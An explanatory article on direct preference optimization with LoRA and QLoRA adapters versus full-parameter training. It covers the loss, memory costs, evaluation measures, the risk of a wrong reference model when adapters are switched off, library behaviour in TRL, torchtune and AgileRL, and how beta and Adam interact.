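# Direct preference optimization with LoRA and QLoRA compared with full-parameter training

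## DPO, LoRA and QLoRA in brief

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fit a separate reward model to people's preferences, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce answers that score well. DPO trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning, using a loss much like that of a yes-or-no classifier.

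The model being trained is called the policy. Full-parameter DPO updates every weight of the policy. Adapter DPO freezes the original weights and trains only a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. QLoRA DPO is adapter DPO with the frozen weights stored in 4 bits each. The adapter versions need far less memory, but there is some dispute about whether they give the same result as full-parameter DPO.

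### Preference pairs and the order of training

A DPO training example consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. *DPO Trainer*, Hugging Face's documentation page for its open-source implementation, gives a simple example in which the prompt is "The sky is", the preferred answer is "blue" and the rejected answer is "green". Real pairs are longer and less clear-cut, and a model can judge them instead of a person. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) built their pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of 64,000 prompts, each with four model answers rated by GPT-4. They used the highest-rated answer as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three, partly to keep the task from being too easy.

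Developers usually run DPO after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate good answers to prompts. When Tunstall and colleagues ran DPO on a base model that had skipped SFT, it learned nothing from the preferences. *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024), a study of more than 300 training runs with LoRA and QLoRA, reports a similar pattern. DPO on harmlessness pairs raised a toxicity score (higher is better) from 1.27 to 3.52 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had already been instruction-tuned, but lowered it from 1.26 to −3.70 for the base Mistral-7B. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, hardly changed in either case, so that test alone would not have revealed the damage.

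Some current pipelines don't use DPO. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, uses reinforcement learning against a reward model so that the policy trains on its own answers rather than a fixed set of preference pairs.

### The loss

For a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of pairs, the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\,\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$$

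Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer ("w" for winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the policy, with trainable parameters $\theta$, assigns to answer $y$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen reference model, which is normally a copy of the policy at the start of DPO. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the dataset, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ (beta) is a positive constant that the developer chooses. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments the model writes in.

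For an answer $y$, $h(y)$ is the natural log of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. Multiplying $h(y)$ by beta gives the answer's implicit reward. The reward margin is the preferred answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's. Dividing this margin by beta gives the raw margin, in nats (units of the natural logarithm), which can be compared between runs with different beta.

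At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so every margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. Suppose training then raises the log-probability of a preferred answer by 2 nats and lowers that of the rejected one by 8. The raw margin is 10, so with beta at 0.1 the reward margin is 1 and the loss on that pair drops to about 0.31. The loss would be the same if the log-probability of the preferred answer had fallen by 5 nats and that of the rejected one by 15, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. According to Hugging Face, DPO typically widens this difference more by making rejected answers less likely than by making preferred ones more likely.

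### Where the loss comes from

The starting point is the objective that RLHF already used. Given a reward $r(x,y)$, find the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

The second term penalizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference's. Beta is the amount of reward subtracted per nat of divergence.

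The problem has an exact solution. Define a policy $\pi^*$ by

$$\log \pi^*(y|x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. A little algebra turns the objective into $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. It is the reference model, tilted towards high-reward answers.

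Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible answer, which nobody can do. The trick of Rafailov and colleagues is to solve the same equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

They then use the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, in which a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. Both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$ term, which cancels in the subtraction, so the probability depends only on the policy and the reference. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the trainable policy and maximizing the likelihood of the observed preferences gives the DPO loss.

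The solution also shows that, in theory, a larger beta keeps the policy closer to the reference. Suppose two answers have rewards that differ by 1. With a beta of 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, the optimal policy multiplies the reference's odds of the higher-reward answer over the other by $e^{10}$, about 22,000. With a beta of 0.5, which they used for summarization, the factor is $e^2$, about 7. The theory assumes that the policy can represent any distribution and that training reaches the optimum. Neither assumption holds exactly for a real network, and a low-rank adapter further restricts what the policy can become.

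### LoRA

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is older than DPO and has nothing to do with preferences in particular. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from the hypothesis that the change a model needs during fine-tuning is much simpler than the model itself. So they froze each pre-trained weight matrix $W$ and trained a correction made of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

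If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d$ by $r$ and $A$ is $r$ by $k$. The rank $r$, usually between 8 and a few hundred, limits how many independent directions the correction can have. LoRA multiplies the correction by alpha divided by $r$, where alpha is a constant. *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* uses rank 16 and alpha 32 for DPO, which gives a factor of 2.

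A 4096 by 4096 matrix, a common size in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, has 16.8 million weights. A rank-16 LoRA adapter for it has 16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072 weights, or 0.78% as many. At rank 64, the share is 3.1%.

Training starts with random numbers in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so their product is zero and the adapter does not initially change the model's behavior. This is convenient for DPO because the policy starts out equal to the reference, and switching the adapter off later restores that reference. After training, one can permanently add $BA$ (with its scaling factor) to $W$, and the finished model runs no slower than the original.

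Anyone using LoRA must choose which matrices get an adapter. Nearly all language models are transformers, which consist of repeated blocks. Each block has four attention matrices (query, key, value and output), which move information between tokens, and two or three larger feed-forward matrices. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices, and many people copied them, but later results favour adapting all of these matrices. In *QLoRA*, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023) matched full fine-tuning of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model when every linear layer had an adapter, but not when only the query and value matrices did. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that on Llama-3.1-8B, an attention-only adapter of rank 256 did worse than a feed-forward-only adapter of rank 128, though the two have almost the same number of parameters. Both findings come from supervised training,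 but they are a reason to check which layers a DPO experiment adapted before blaming LoRA itself for a poor score.

### QLoRA

LoRA shrinks the trainable part of the model but leaves the frozen part at full size. QLoRA (Dettmers et al.) also compresses the frozen part. It splits each weight matrix into blocks of 64 weights, divides each block by its largest absolute value, and rounds every weight to one of the 16 levels that 4 bits can encode. The levels are unevenly spaced to match the bell curve that trained weights tend to follow, so that each level represents about the same number of weights.

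QLoRA uses the 4-bit numbers only for storage. To run a layer, the software expands its weights to 16 bits, multiplies, and adds the output of the adapter, which stays in 16-bit precision. Gradients pass back through the frozen weights but change only the adapter. Expanding the weights does not restore the information lost in rounding, so the base model under a QLoRA adapter differs slightly from the 16-bit original. Dettmers and colleagues found that, in supervised fine-tuning, this difference did not measurably reduce performance on their benchmarks. They also cut the memory needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model from more than 780 GB to under 48 GB, which fits on a single professional graphics card.

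### Why full-parameter DPO is expensive

Training a weight takes much more memory than storing it. The *ZeRO* paper (2019) gives a figure of 16 bytes per parameter for the usual set-up with the Adam optimizer: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for the optimizer's states, which are a high-precision copy of the weight and two running averages. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) uses the same figure as its convention, and *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) gives the equivalent rule of thumb of 16 GB per billion parameters.

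DPO also requires a second model, the reference, because the loss uses its log-probabilities for every answer. The reference needs no gradients or optimizer states, so it takes 2 bytes of memory per parameter. The approximate memory requirements for a model of 7 billion parameters with a rank-16 adapter on every linear layer (about 40 million adapter parameters in the Llama design) are as follows.

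| Memory in GB | Full-parameter DPO | Adapter DPO, 16-bit base | QLoRA DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | 14 | 14 | 5 |
| Their gradients and optimizer states | 98 | 0 | 0 |
| Adapter, with gradients and optimizer states | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Separate reference model | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 126 | about 15 | about 6 |

The figures in all three columns exclude activations, the intermediate results that training keeps for the backward pass, which can be large for long answers. A developer can also compute the reference model's log-probabilities once, before training, which would save 14 GB of the 126 by not keeping that model in memory. The optimizer uses most of the memory in full-parameter DPO.

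### How to measure the result

Most training software logs two measures that come directly from the loss. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer has the higher implicit reward. The average reward margin is the mean difference between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers. Accuracy ignores the size of this difference, and the margin depends on beta, so comparisons use the raw margin. Both measures describe how the policy rates answers written by others, and they may not reflect what it writes itself.

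Researchers mostly use a strong model to grade replies. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, which has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, in eight categories. GPT-4 grades every reply from 1 to 10, and the score is the mean. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. But when they swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases. With just 80 questions, a difference of a tenth of a point between two models means little.

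AlpacaEval has 805 single-turn instructions and scores a model by its win rate, which is how often the judge prefers the model's answer to a baseline's. Tunstall and colleagues reported 90.6% for Zephyr against text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, but later versions use the much stronger GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline, so win rates from the two versions are not comparable. Win rates also depend on answer length. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo's own win rate ranged from 22.9% when it was asked for concise answers to 64.3% when it was asked for detailed ones. Their length-controlled win rate uses a regression to estimate the result at equal length, which narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%.

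Those measures concern alignment strength, meaning how far training moved behaviour in the preferred direction. Drift, how far the policy has moved from the reference in any direction, calls for the KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

Drift from the reference model can be estimated by sampling answers from the policy and averaging the difference between the log-probabilities that the policy and the reference assign to them. Few DPO trainers do this during a run, so experimenters often use changes in the log-probabilities of the dataset's answers instead. This is a weaker measure because the policy may rarely generate those answers. Drift may also reduce the model's capabilities, which are measured separately, for example by MMLU score.

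### The question

Much of the evidence comparing LoRA with full-parameter training comes from training methods other than DPO. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on programming and mathematics, and one might expect the result in its title to carry over to DPO. Thinking Machines found that LoRA did not learn less in supervised fine-tuning on small and medium datasets, nor in reinforcement learning, where even rank 1 was enough. This held when the adapters covered all layers and each method used its own best learning rate, which was about ten times higher for LoRA. Neither group tested DPO, whose loss compares the model being trained with the starting model in every term.

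The question is whether adapter DPO, given the same starting model and the same preference pairs, reaches the same behaviour as full-parameter DPO, and whether it moves the model less. These are hard to separate because an adapter run that drifts half as far and also scores lower may be no different from a full-parameter run stopped early. Rafailov and colleagues met the same difficulty when they compared DPO with reinforcement learning, and plotted each policy's reward against its KL divergence from the reference model over 22 runs with different settings. A fair comparison of adapter and full-parameter DPO would need the same kind of plot, or at least a learning rate chosen separately for each.

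## Using the model with its adapter switched off as the reference

Because LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, adapter DPO can compute the reference model's log-probabilities by running the policy with its adapter switched off, so it does not need a second model. This reference is the same one full-parameter DPO would use if the frozen weights are those of the model at the start of DPO. They often are not, because the developer also ran SFT with an adapter. The loss may then compare the policy with the wrong model, and training can finish without an error message.

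### One training step

For a single preference pair, a step goes as follows.

1. The trainer puts two sequences in a batch, the prompt with the preferred answer and the prompt with the rejected one, and runs them through the model with the adapter on. Each adapted layer turns its input $x$ into $Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}BAx$. The trainer keeps the intermediate results, which it needs for the gradients.
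2. It runs the same batch with the adapter off, so that each layer outputs just $Wx$. It does not track gradients here, and can discard intermediate results as it goes.
3. For each pass, it adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens and ignores the prompt's. This gives four totals: one for each answer under the policy, and one for each under the reference.
4. It subtracts the reference's totals from the policy's to get $h(y_w)$ and $h(y_l)$, and puts their difference into the DPO loss.
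5. It computes gradients through the adapter-on pass and updates $A$ and $B$.

Hugging Face's *Training customization* gives example code for nearly the same sequence, but with a separate reference model and a different loss in the last line. The adapter version calls the model being trained, with its adapter switched off, instead of the reference model. In torchtune, a fine-tuning library for PyTorch, a flag controls the switch. According to PyTorch's *disable_adapter*, the function marks every adapter in the model as disabled, then clears the marks after the reference pass.

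Before the first update, $B$ is zero, so the two passes give the same log-probabilities. Every margin is therefore zero, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ for any beta. Training can still start because the gradient for $B$ depends on $A$, which has random initial values. Only the gradient for $A$ is zero until $B$ changes. Dropout, which randomly zeroes some values during training, could make the two passes differ, so TRL (Hugging Face's training library) disables it in both models by default.

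All this assumes LoRA's usual initialization, the default in Hugging Face's adapter library, PEFT. The library also offers others, such as PiSSA and LoftQ. PiSSA, which is meant to speed up convergence, moves the largest components of each weight matrix from the frozen weights into the adapter. With the adapter switched off, the model lacks those components and is useless as a reference. LoftQ fits the adapter to offset some of the rounding error from 4-bit quantization, so switching the adapter off brings that error back. Anyone who uses either initialization for DPO needs to obtain the reference another way.

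### What it saves

For a 7-billion-parameter model in 16-bit precision, keeping a separate reference model in memory would raise the total memory for weights, adapter and optimizer from about 15 GB to about 29 GB.

With a 4-bit base, the saving is smaller. Seven billion weights at 4 bits each take 3.5 GB. QLoRA also stores a scaling constant for every block of 64 weights, which adds half a bit per weight, or about 0.4 GB. Optionally quantizing these constants too saves around 0.4 bits per parameter, according to Hugging Face's *PEFT Integration*. Some parts of the model, such as the embedding table, normally stay in 16 bits, so a second 4-bit copy would realistically take 4 to 5 GB. That would still nearly double the 6 GB that QLoRA DPO needs before activations.

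These figures depend on the precision in which the software loads the model. Recent versions of TRL load 32-bit weights if the user gives a model's name without a precision, as Hugging Face notes, and the 14 GB becomes 28 GB. Loading a separate reference in 8 bits takes 7 GB, but an 8-bit reference differs slightly from a 16-bit policy, so the margins no longer start at exactly zero.

The main alternative is to compute the reference's log-probabilities before training and store one number per answer. For 64,000 pairs, that is 128,000 numbers, or about half a megabyte. This can save time, but it saves hardly any memory because adapter DPO, unlike full-parameter DPO, has no second model to remove.

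Precomputing the reference log-probabilities reduces computation by about 17% over three epochs (passes through the dataset), TRL's default. If a forward pass takes one unit of computation, the backward pass takes roughly one more when the base weights are frozen, because the trainer skips their gradients. TRL also uses gradient checkpointing by default, which repeats the forward pass to save memory and adds a third unit. The reference pass adds a fourth, so three epochs take 12 units per pair. With precomputing, the reference pass runs once instead of three times, and the total falls to 10. Precomputing saves nothing in a single epoch, because each answer needs one reference pass either way.

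TRL does not support precomputing reference log-probabilities with streaming datasets or with its option to update the reference during training. Precomputing also does not correct a wrong reference. If the trainer has picked the wrong model, it stores that model's log-probabilities and uses them for the whole run.

### When SFT also produced an adapter

This method is easiest when the SFT model exists as one complete set of weights. The developer loads it, adds a new adapter and starts DPO, and switching the adapter off restores the SFT model. An example in Hugging Face's TRL 0.9.4 documentation loads an SFT version of Zephyr in 4 bits, adds a rank-16 adapter and passes no reference model.

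But people who train with LoRA or QLoRA because they are short of GPU memory tend to use it for SFT as well, so their SFT model consists of the pretrained weights plus an SFT adapter. If DPO continues to train that adapter, the policy correctly starts as the SFT model, but switching the adapter off removes the SFT along with the DPO. The reference is then the pretrained model, which may never have learned to answer questions in a chat format.

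Training a second adapter on top of the SFT adapter does not necessarily make the SFT model the reference. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, `disable_adapters()` disables all attached adapters and leaves the base model. The torchtune function also disables every adapter it finds. A developer who wants to disable only the newer adapter has to set that up explicitly.

### What a wrong reference does to the loss and to beta

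Suppose SFT raised the log-probability of typical answers by 0.1 nats per token, and a pair has a preferred answer of 300 tokens and a rejected answer of 200. The SFT model then assigns the preferred answer a log-probability 30 nats higher than the pretrained model does, and the rejected answer one 20 nats higher. If the reference is the pretrained model by mistake, the raw margin is 10 nats before DPO starts. With beta at 0.1, the reward margin is 1 and the initial loss is 0.31 instead of 0.69.

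If the lengths are swapped, so that the preferred answer has 200 tokens and the rejected one 300, the raw margin starts at −10, the reward margin at −1, and the loss at 1.31. The gradient on a pair is proportional to $\sigma$ of minus its reward margin. This factor starts at 0.27 on the first pair and 0.73 on the second, whereas with the correct reference it would start at 0.5 on both. The mistake therefore gives almost three times as much weight to pairs where the preferred answer is shorter, for reasons unrelated to people's preferences.

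In general, the wrong reference adds a constant to each pair's raw margin:

$$c = \big[\log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_w|x) - \log \pi_{\text{pre}}(y_w|x)\big] - \big[\log \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_l|x) - \log \pi_{\text{pre}}(y_l|x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_{\text{pre}}$ is the pretrained model. With beta at 0.1, the loss on a pair falls to 0.31 when the raw margin reaches 10 nats. DPO has to produce all 10 nats if the reference is right, but $10 - c$ if it is wrong, which is 0 for the first pair ($c = 10$) and 20 nats for the other ($c = -10$).

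The error also makes a larger beta pull the policy back towards the pretrained model. In the exact solution given earlier, the optimal policy multiplies the reference's odds between two answers by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward. Suppose the pretrained model gives a rambling answer 20 times the probability of a good one, SFT has reversed these odds, and the good answer's reward is higher by 1. The optimal odds of the good answer over the rambling one are then approximately as follows.

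| Beta | SFT model as reference | Pretrained model as reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 440,000 to 1 | 1,100 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 150 to 1 | 1 to 2.7 |
| 1 | 55 to 1 | 1 to 7.4 |
| Very large | 20 to 1 | 1 to 20 |

With beta at 0.5 and the wrong reference, the optimal policy prefers the rambling answer, even though both SFT and the preference data favour the good one. A real run starts from the SFT weights and may stop long before reaching the optimum, so the damage may be smaller. But a developer who raises beta to be careful would increase the damage.

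This kind of error can spoil a comparison of adapter and full-parameter DPO. Full-parameter DPO normally uses a complete copy of the SFT model as its reference. If the LoRA run uses the pretrained model instead, the two runs optimize different objectives, and LoRA may not be the cause of a difference in their scores. The logged rewards aren't comparable either, because the LoRA run's rewards include the effect of SFT.

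### Three ways to keep the SFT model as the reference

For models that went through SFT with LoRA or QLoRA, Hugging Face set out three arrangements in the documentation of TRL 0.9.4.

The most direct approach is to load the model twice, each time with the SFT adapter, and use one copy as the policy and the other as the reference. Hugging Face calls this very inefficient, since it gives up the whole memory saving.

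Another option is to merge the SFT adapter into the base weights, then add a new adapter for DPO. The merged weights are the SFT model, so switching the new adapter off gives the right reference. With a 16-bit base, this uses no extra memory during training. However, the developer has to store the merged model, which takes several gigabytes on disk, compared with a few megabytes for the SFT adapter, and the DPO adapter will only work properly on that merged model. A 4-bit base has a further problem, which the next part explains.

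The last option is to load the SFT adapter twice onto a single base model, under names such as "train" and "reference". The trainer activates "train" for the policy's pass and "reference" for the reference pass, and updates only "train". Both start as copies of the SFT adapter, so they are identical at step 0. The second adapter takes extra memory, which is 80 MB in 16-bit precision for the rank-16 adapter with 40 million parameters in the earlier memory table.

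| Arrangement | Extra memory, 7B model in 16 bits | Extra memory, 7B model in 4 bits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two model copies | 14 GB | 4 to 5 GB | Memory |
| Merge, then add a new adapter | None | None if requantized, about 9 GB if left in 16 bits | Requantizing changes the model |
| SFT adapter loaded under two names | 0.08 GB | 0.08 GB | DPO inherits the SFT adapter's rank and layers |

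After the SFT adapter is merged into the base model, the DPO adapter can have any rank and cover any layers. With two named adapters, the trainable one starts as a copy of the SFT adapter, so it has the same rank and covers the same layers. The change that DPO makes is then the difference between the trained and frozen products, each of rank $r$, and this difference can have a rank of up to $2r$. The policy may therefore have had different amounts of freedom in two papers that both report rank-16 adapter DPO.

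### Merging and requantizing a QLoRA adapter

A QLoRA adapter learns to correct the rounded weights of the 4-bit base. The SFT model uses $\hat{W} + \Delta$, where $\hat{W}$ is a rounded weight matrix expanded back to 16 bits and $\Delta$ is the SFT adapter's correction. Adding $\Delta$ to the original 16-bit matrix $W$ instead gives $W + \Delta$, a model that nobody trained or tested. Hugging Face, following a suggestion by Benjamin Marie, recommends expanding the 4-bit base before merging the adapter into it.

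This preserves the SFT model almost exactly but produces a 16-bit model. The developer can keep it in 16 bits and use about 14 GB instead of 5, or round it to 4 bits again and lose some of what it learned in SFT.

Rounding a merged weight back to 4 bits can erase the change SFT made or enlarge it. Suppose two neighbouring 4-bit levels represent 0.0129 and 0.0197, and a base weight is 0.0129. If SFT adds 0.002, the merged weight is 0.0149, which rounds back to 0.0129, so the change is lost. If SFT adds 0.004, the merged weight is 0.0169, which rounds up to 0.0197, so the change grows from 0.004 to 0.0068.

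Every weight of the expanded base starts exactly on a quantization level, so rounding removes any change smaller than half the distance to the next level, unless the largest weight in the block changes, which moves all the levels slightly. If all the changes were that small, requantizing would restore the pretrained 4-bit model and erase the SFT. A typical adapter makes changes of many sizes, so how much of the SFT survives has to be measured in each case.

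After requantizing, the policy and the reference both start from the altered model, so they still match at step 0. The DPO loss is internally consistent, but both models differ from the SFT model that the developer evaluated. Anyone who compares this run with full-parameter DPO from the 16-bit SFT model is comparing runs with different starting points and references. Loading the adapter under two names avoids this because it requires no merging.

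### How TRL changed

The way TRL chooses its reference has changed several times, so the same script can mean different things in different versions.

Early users were often unsure whether they had to supply a reference model. A GitHub discussion about a notebook for training Mistral-7B, *ref_model not needed in Fine_tune_a_Mistral_7b_model_with_DPO.ipynb*, describes a runtime error from passing one to the trainer. Deleting the argument fixed the error and also solved one reader's memory problem on Google Colab. This was the right advice for a complete SFT model with a new adapter, but it would have been wrong for a policy that continued to train an SFT adapter if the trainer then switched that adapter off.

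Version 0.7.3 fixed part of the problem. According to its release notes, Hugging Face's *IterativeTrainer, NEFTune and major bugfixes for DPOTrainer and Distributed Training*, the trainer would merge an initial adapter if the user also supplied a configuration for a new one. This automated the merge arrangement but kept its drawback for 4-bit models. It did not cover users who passed an adapted model without a new configuration to continue training the same adapter.

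Named adapters solved that case. The documentation from shortly after 0.7.3 does not yet list them among the trainer's arguments, but by 0.9.4 users could set `model_adapter_name` and `ref_adapter_name`. The default was still to switch the adapter off, so users had to know about the problem to use them.

Hugging Face released TRL 1.0 on 31 March 2026 and put the DPO trainer in the part of the library it promises to keep stable. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) explains that other projects with thousands of users had built on TRL, and that renaming an argument or changing a default would immediately cause them trouble. The current DPO configuration no longer has the two adapter names. Instead, if the user supplies no reference, the trainer uses the initial policy, which is the model as it was before DPO started.

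For a model that already has an adapter, the current instructions are to load the adapter as trainable and pass the model to the trainer without a new adapter configuration. Under the rule, the reference must then be the base model plus the adapter as loaded. Switching all adapters off would leave only the base model, so the trainer has to preserve the adapter's starting values, for example as a frozen copy. The documentation does not cover how the trainer does this, so it is worth checking the installed version with the test at the end of this section.

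The rule can also surprise people who train in stages. If someone stops a DPO run, saves the adapter, and later loads it into a new run on the same pairs, the initial policy is the half-trained model. The loss starts again at 0.693, and beta keeps the policy close to where the earlier run ended instead of to the SFT model. The policy can then drift further from the SFT model than it would have in a single run with the same total number of steps.

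### torchtune and AgileRL

The `disable_adapter` function in torchtune takes only the model as its argument, so developers can't use it to choose among adapters. PyTorch describes its use in DPO as treating the adapter as the policy and the base model as the reference. This is simple, and it is correct if the base model contains the SFT model. A developer with a separate SFT adapter has to merge it into the base model before DPO.

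The reinforcement learning library AgileRL has the opposite default. Its *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)* describes a dedicated reference adapter that holds a frozen snapshot of the policy's adapter. If users turn this off, the library disables the policy's adapter to get the reference, as torchtune does. When AgileRL loads a checkpoint, it copies the trained adapter into the reference slot, so the model at the end of SFT becomes the reference for DPO.

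A separate reference adapter requires memory for one more adapter, which is tiny next to the base model. It also allows the reference to be updated during training, and AgileRL has a function for this. TRL has a similar option that periodically blends the policy into the reference, but TRL doesn't support it for adapter runs without a standalone reference model. When the reference is the model with its adapter switched off, there are no separate reference weights to update.

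In AgileRL, loading a checkpoint fails by default if its LoRA settings differ from those of the new run. The user can instead set the library to reconcile them, in which case it uses the larger rank and pads the smaller adapter to fit. Failing is the better default for someone studying the effect of rank, because silent padding could turn a planned rank-16 run into a rank-64 one.

### The step-0 check

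The quickest way to detect a wrong reference is to look at the metrics before the first update. If the reference is the model at the start of DPO, the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers are both zero and the DPO loss is 0.693.

The average margin and the reward accuracy are not enough to detect a wrong reference. Suppose a dataset is split equally between the two kinds of pair in the example above, and the pretrained model is wrongly used as the reference. Half of the reward margins are 1 and half are −1, so the average margin is zero and the accuracy is 50%, which looks like an untrained policy. But the average loss is 0.81, and the average reward of the preferred answers is 2.5. In a correct run, the accuracy may well be 0% at step 0, because the two rewards in each pair are equal and TRL counts a pair only if the preferred answer's reward is strictly higher.

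By default, TRL does not report the first step separately. Current versions log every 10 steps and version 0.9.4 logged every 500, so training has already changed the policy by the first log. Setting `logging_first_step` to true makes TRL report the first step, whose loss it computes before changing any weights. The `eval_on_start` option runs an evaluation before training.

The rewards are a more reliable sign than the loss, because some trainers add other terms to the loss. By default, AgileRL adds a term that trains the policy to give preferred answers a high probability, so its total loss does not start at 0.693 even when the reference is right. Small rewards on either side of zero can come from 16-bit rounding, for instance if the trainer precomputed the reference's log-probabilities with a different batch size. Rewards of 2 or 3, as in the example, are far too large to come from rounding.

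The check cannot detect an error that the policy and the reference share. If a script fails to load the SFT adapter, both start as the pretrained model and the initial loss is still 0.693. The same happens after a bad merge or a damaging requantization. To rule these out, a developer can score a few dozen answers with the SFT model exactly as it was evaluated and compare the log-probabilities with those the DPO trainer computes for its reference. The two sets should agree to within rounding error.

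## What beta, rank and learning rate control in theory

In the exact solution given earlier, beta alone determines how far the policy moves from the reference for a given reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, also describes beta as the setting that balances reward against KL divergence. But a real DPO run may stop long before reaching that solution. How far it gets then depends mainly on the learning rate and the number of steps and, for an adapter, on alpha and rank. Beta starts to matter once the margins have grown large.

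### The gradient for one pair

For a pair with raw margin $m$, the DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$. The reference is frozen, so only the policy's log-probabilities depend on the weights, and the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big]$$

The optimizer moves the weights against this gradient, which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Beta appears twice, as a constant multiplier at the front and inside the sigmoid factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$. The sigmoid factor starts at 0.5 and changes during training. It falls towards 0 as the margin grows and rises towards 1 if the margin becomes negative, so pairs that the policy ranks wrongly get more weight. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version of the method without this weighting could cause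 the language model to degenerate.

The bracket affects likely and unlikely answers differently. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that the gradient of a log-probability is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability, so updates are stronger for answers that are already unlikely. For a single token with probability $p$, the derivative of its log-probability with respect to its own score (the number that the model converts into a probability) is $1-p$. This derivative is 0.1 for a preferred token with probability 0.9, whose log-probability can rise by at most 0.105 nats, and 0.99 for a rejected token with probability 0.01, whose log-probability can fall without limit. This helps explain why DPO tends to widen margins by making rejected answers less likely. The sigmoid factor is the only part of the loss that slows this fall.

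### Adam cancels the constant factor

Most DPO runs use the Adam optimizer or a close variant. For each weight, Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, showed that multiplying every gradient by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged, because the constant cancels, and that the learning rate roughly limits how far a weight can move in one step.

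At the start of DPO, the sigmoid factor in the gradient is 0.5 for every preference pair, so gradients with beta at 0.1 are ten times as large as those with beta at 0.01. Plain gradient descent would take steps ten times as large, but Adam takes steps of the same size, so the two runs begin on almost the same path. Over 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, no weight can move much more than 0.0005, whatever beta is.

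The cancellation is not exact, because Adam adds a small constant epsilon to the denominator. Kingma and Ba suggest 10⁻⁸. If a gradient with norm 1 is spread evenly over 7 billion weights, each entry is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, over a thousand times epsilon, so a tenfold cut in beta has little effect. Weights with much smaller gradients would change more slowly. For an adapter with 40 million weights and the same gradient norm, each entry would be 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, so epsilon matters even less.

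Gradient clipping can matter more. It shrinks any gradient whose norm exceeds a limit, often 1. Suppose the norm varies between 0.5 and 5 across batches when beta is 0.1. Clipping then reduces the influence of the batches with the largest gradients. With beta at 0.01, the norm varies between 0.05 and 0.5, so clipping never applies and those batches keep their full influence.

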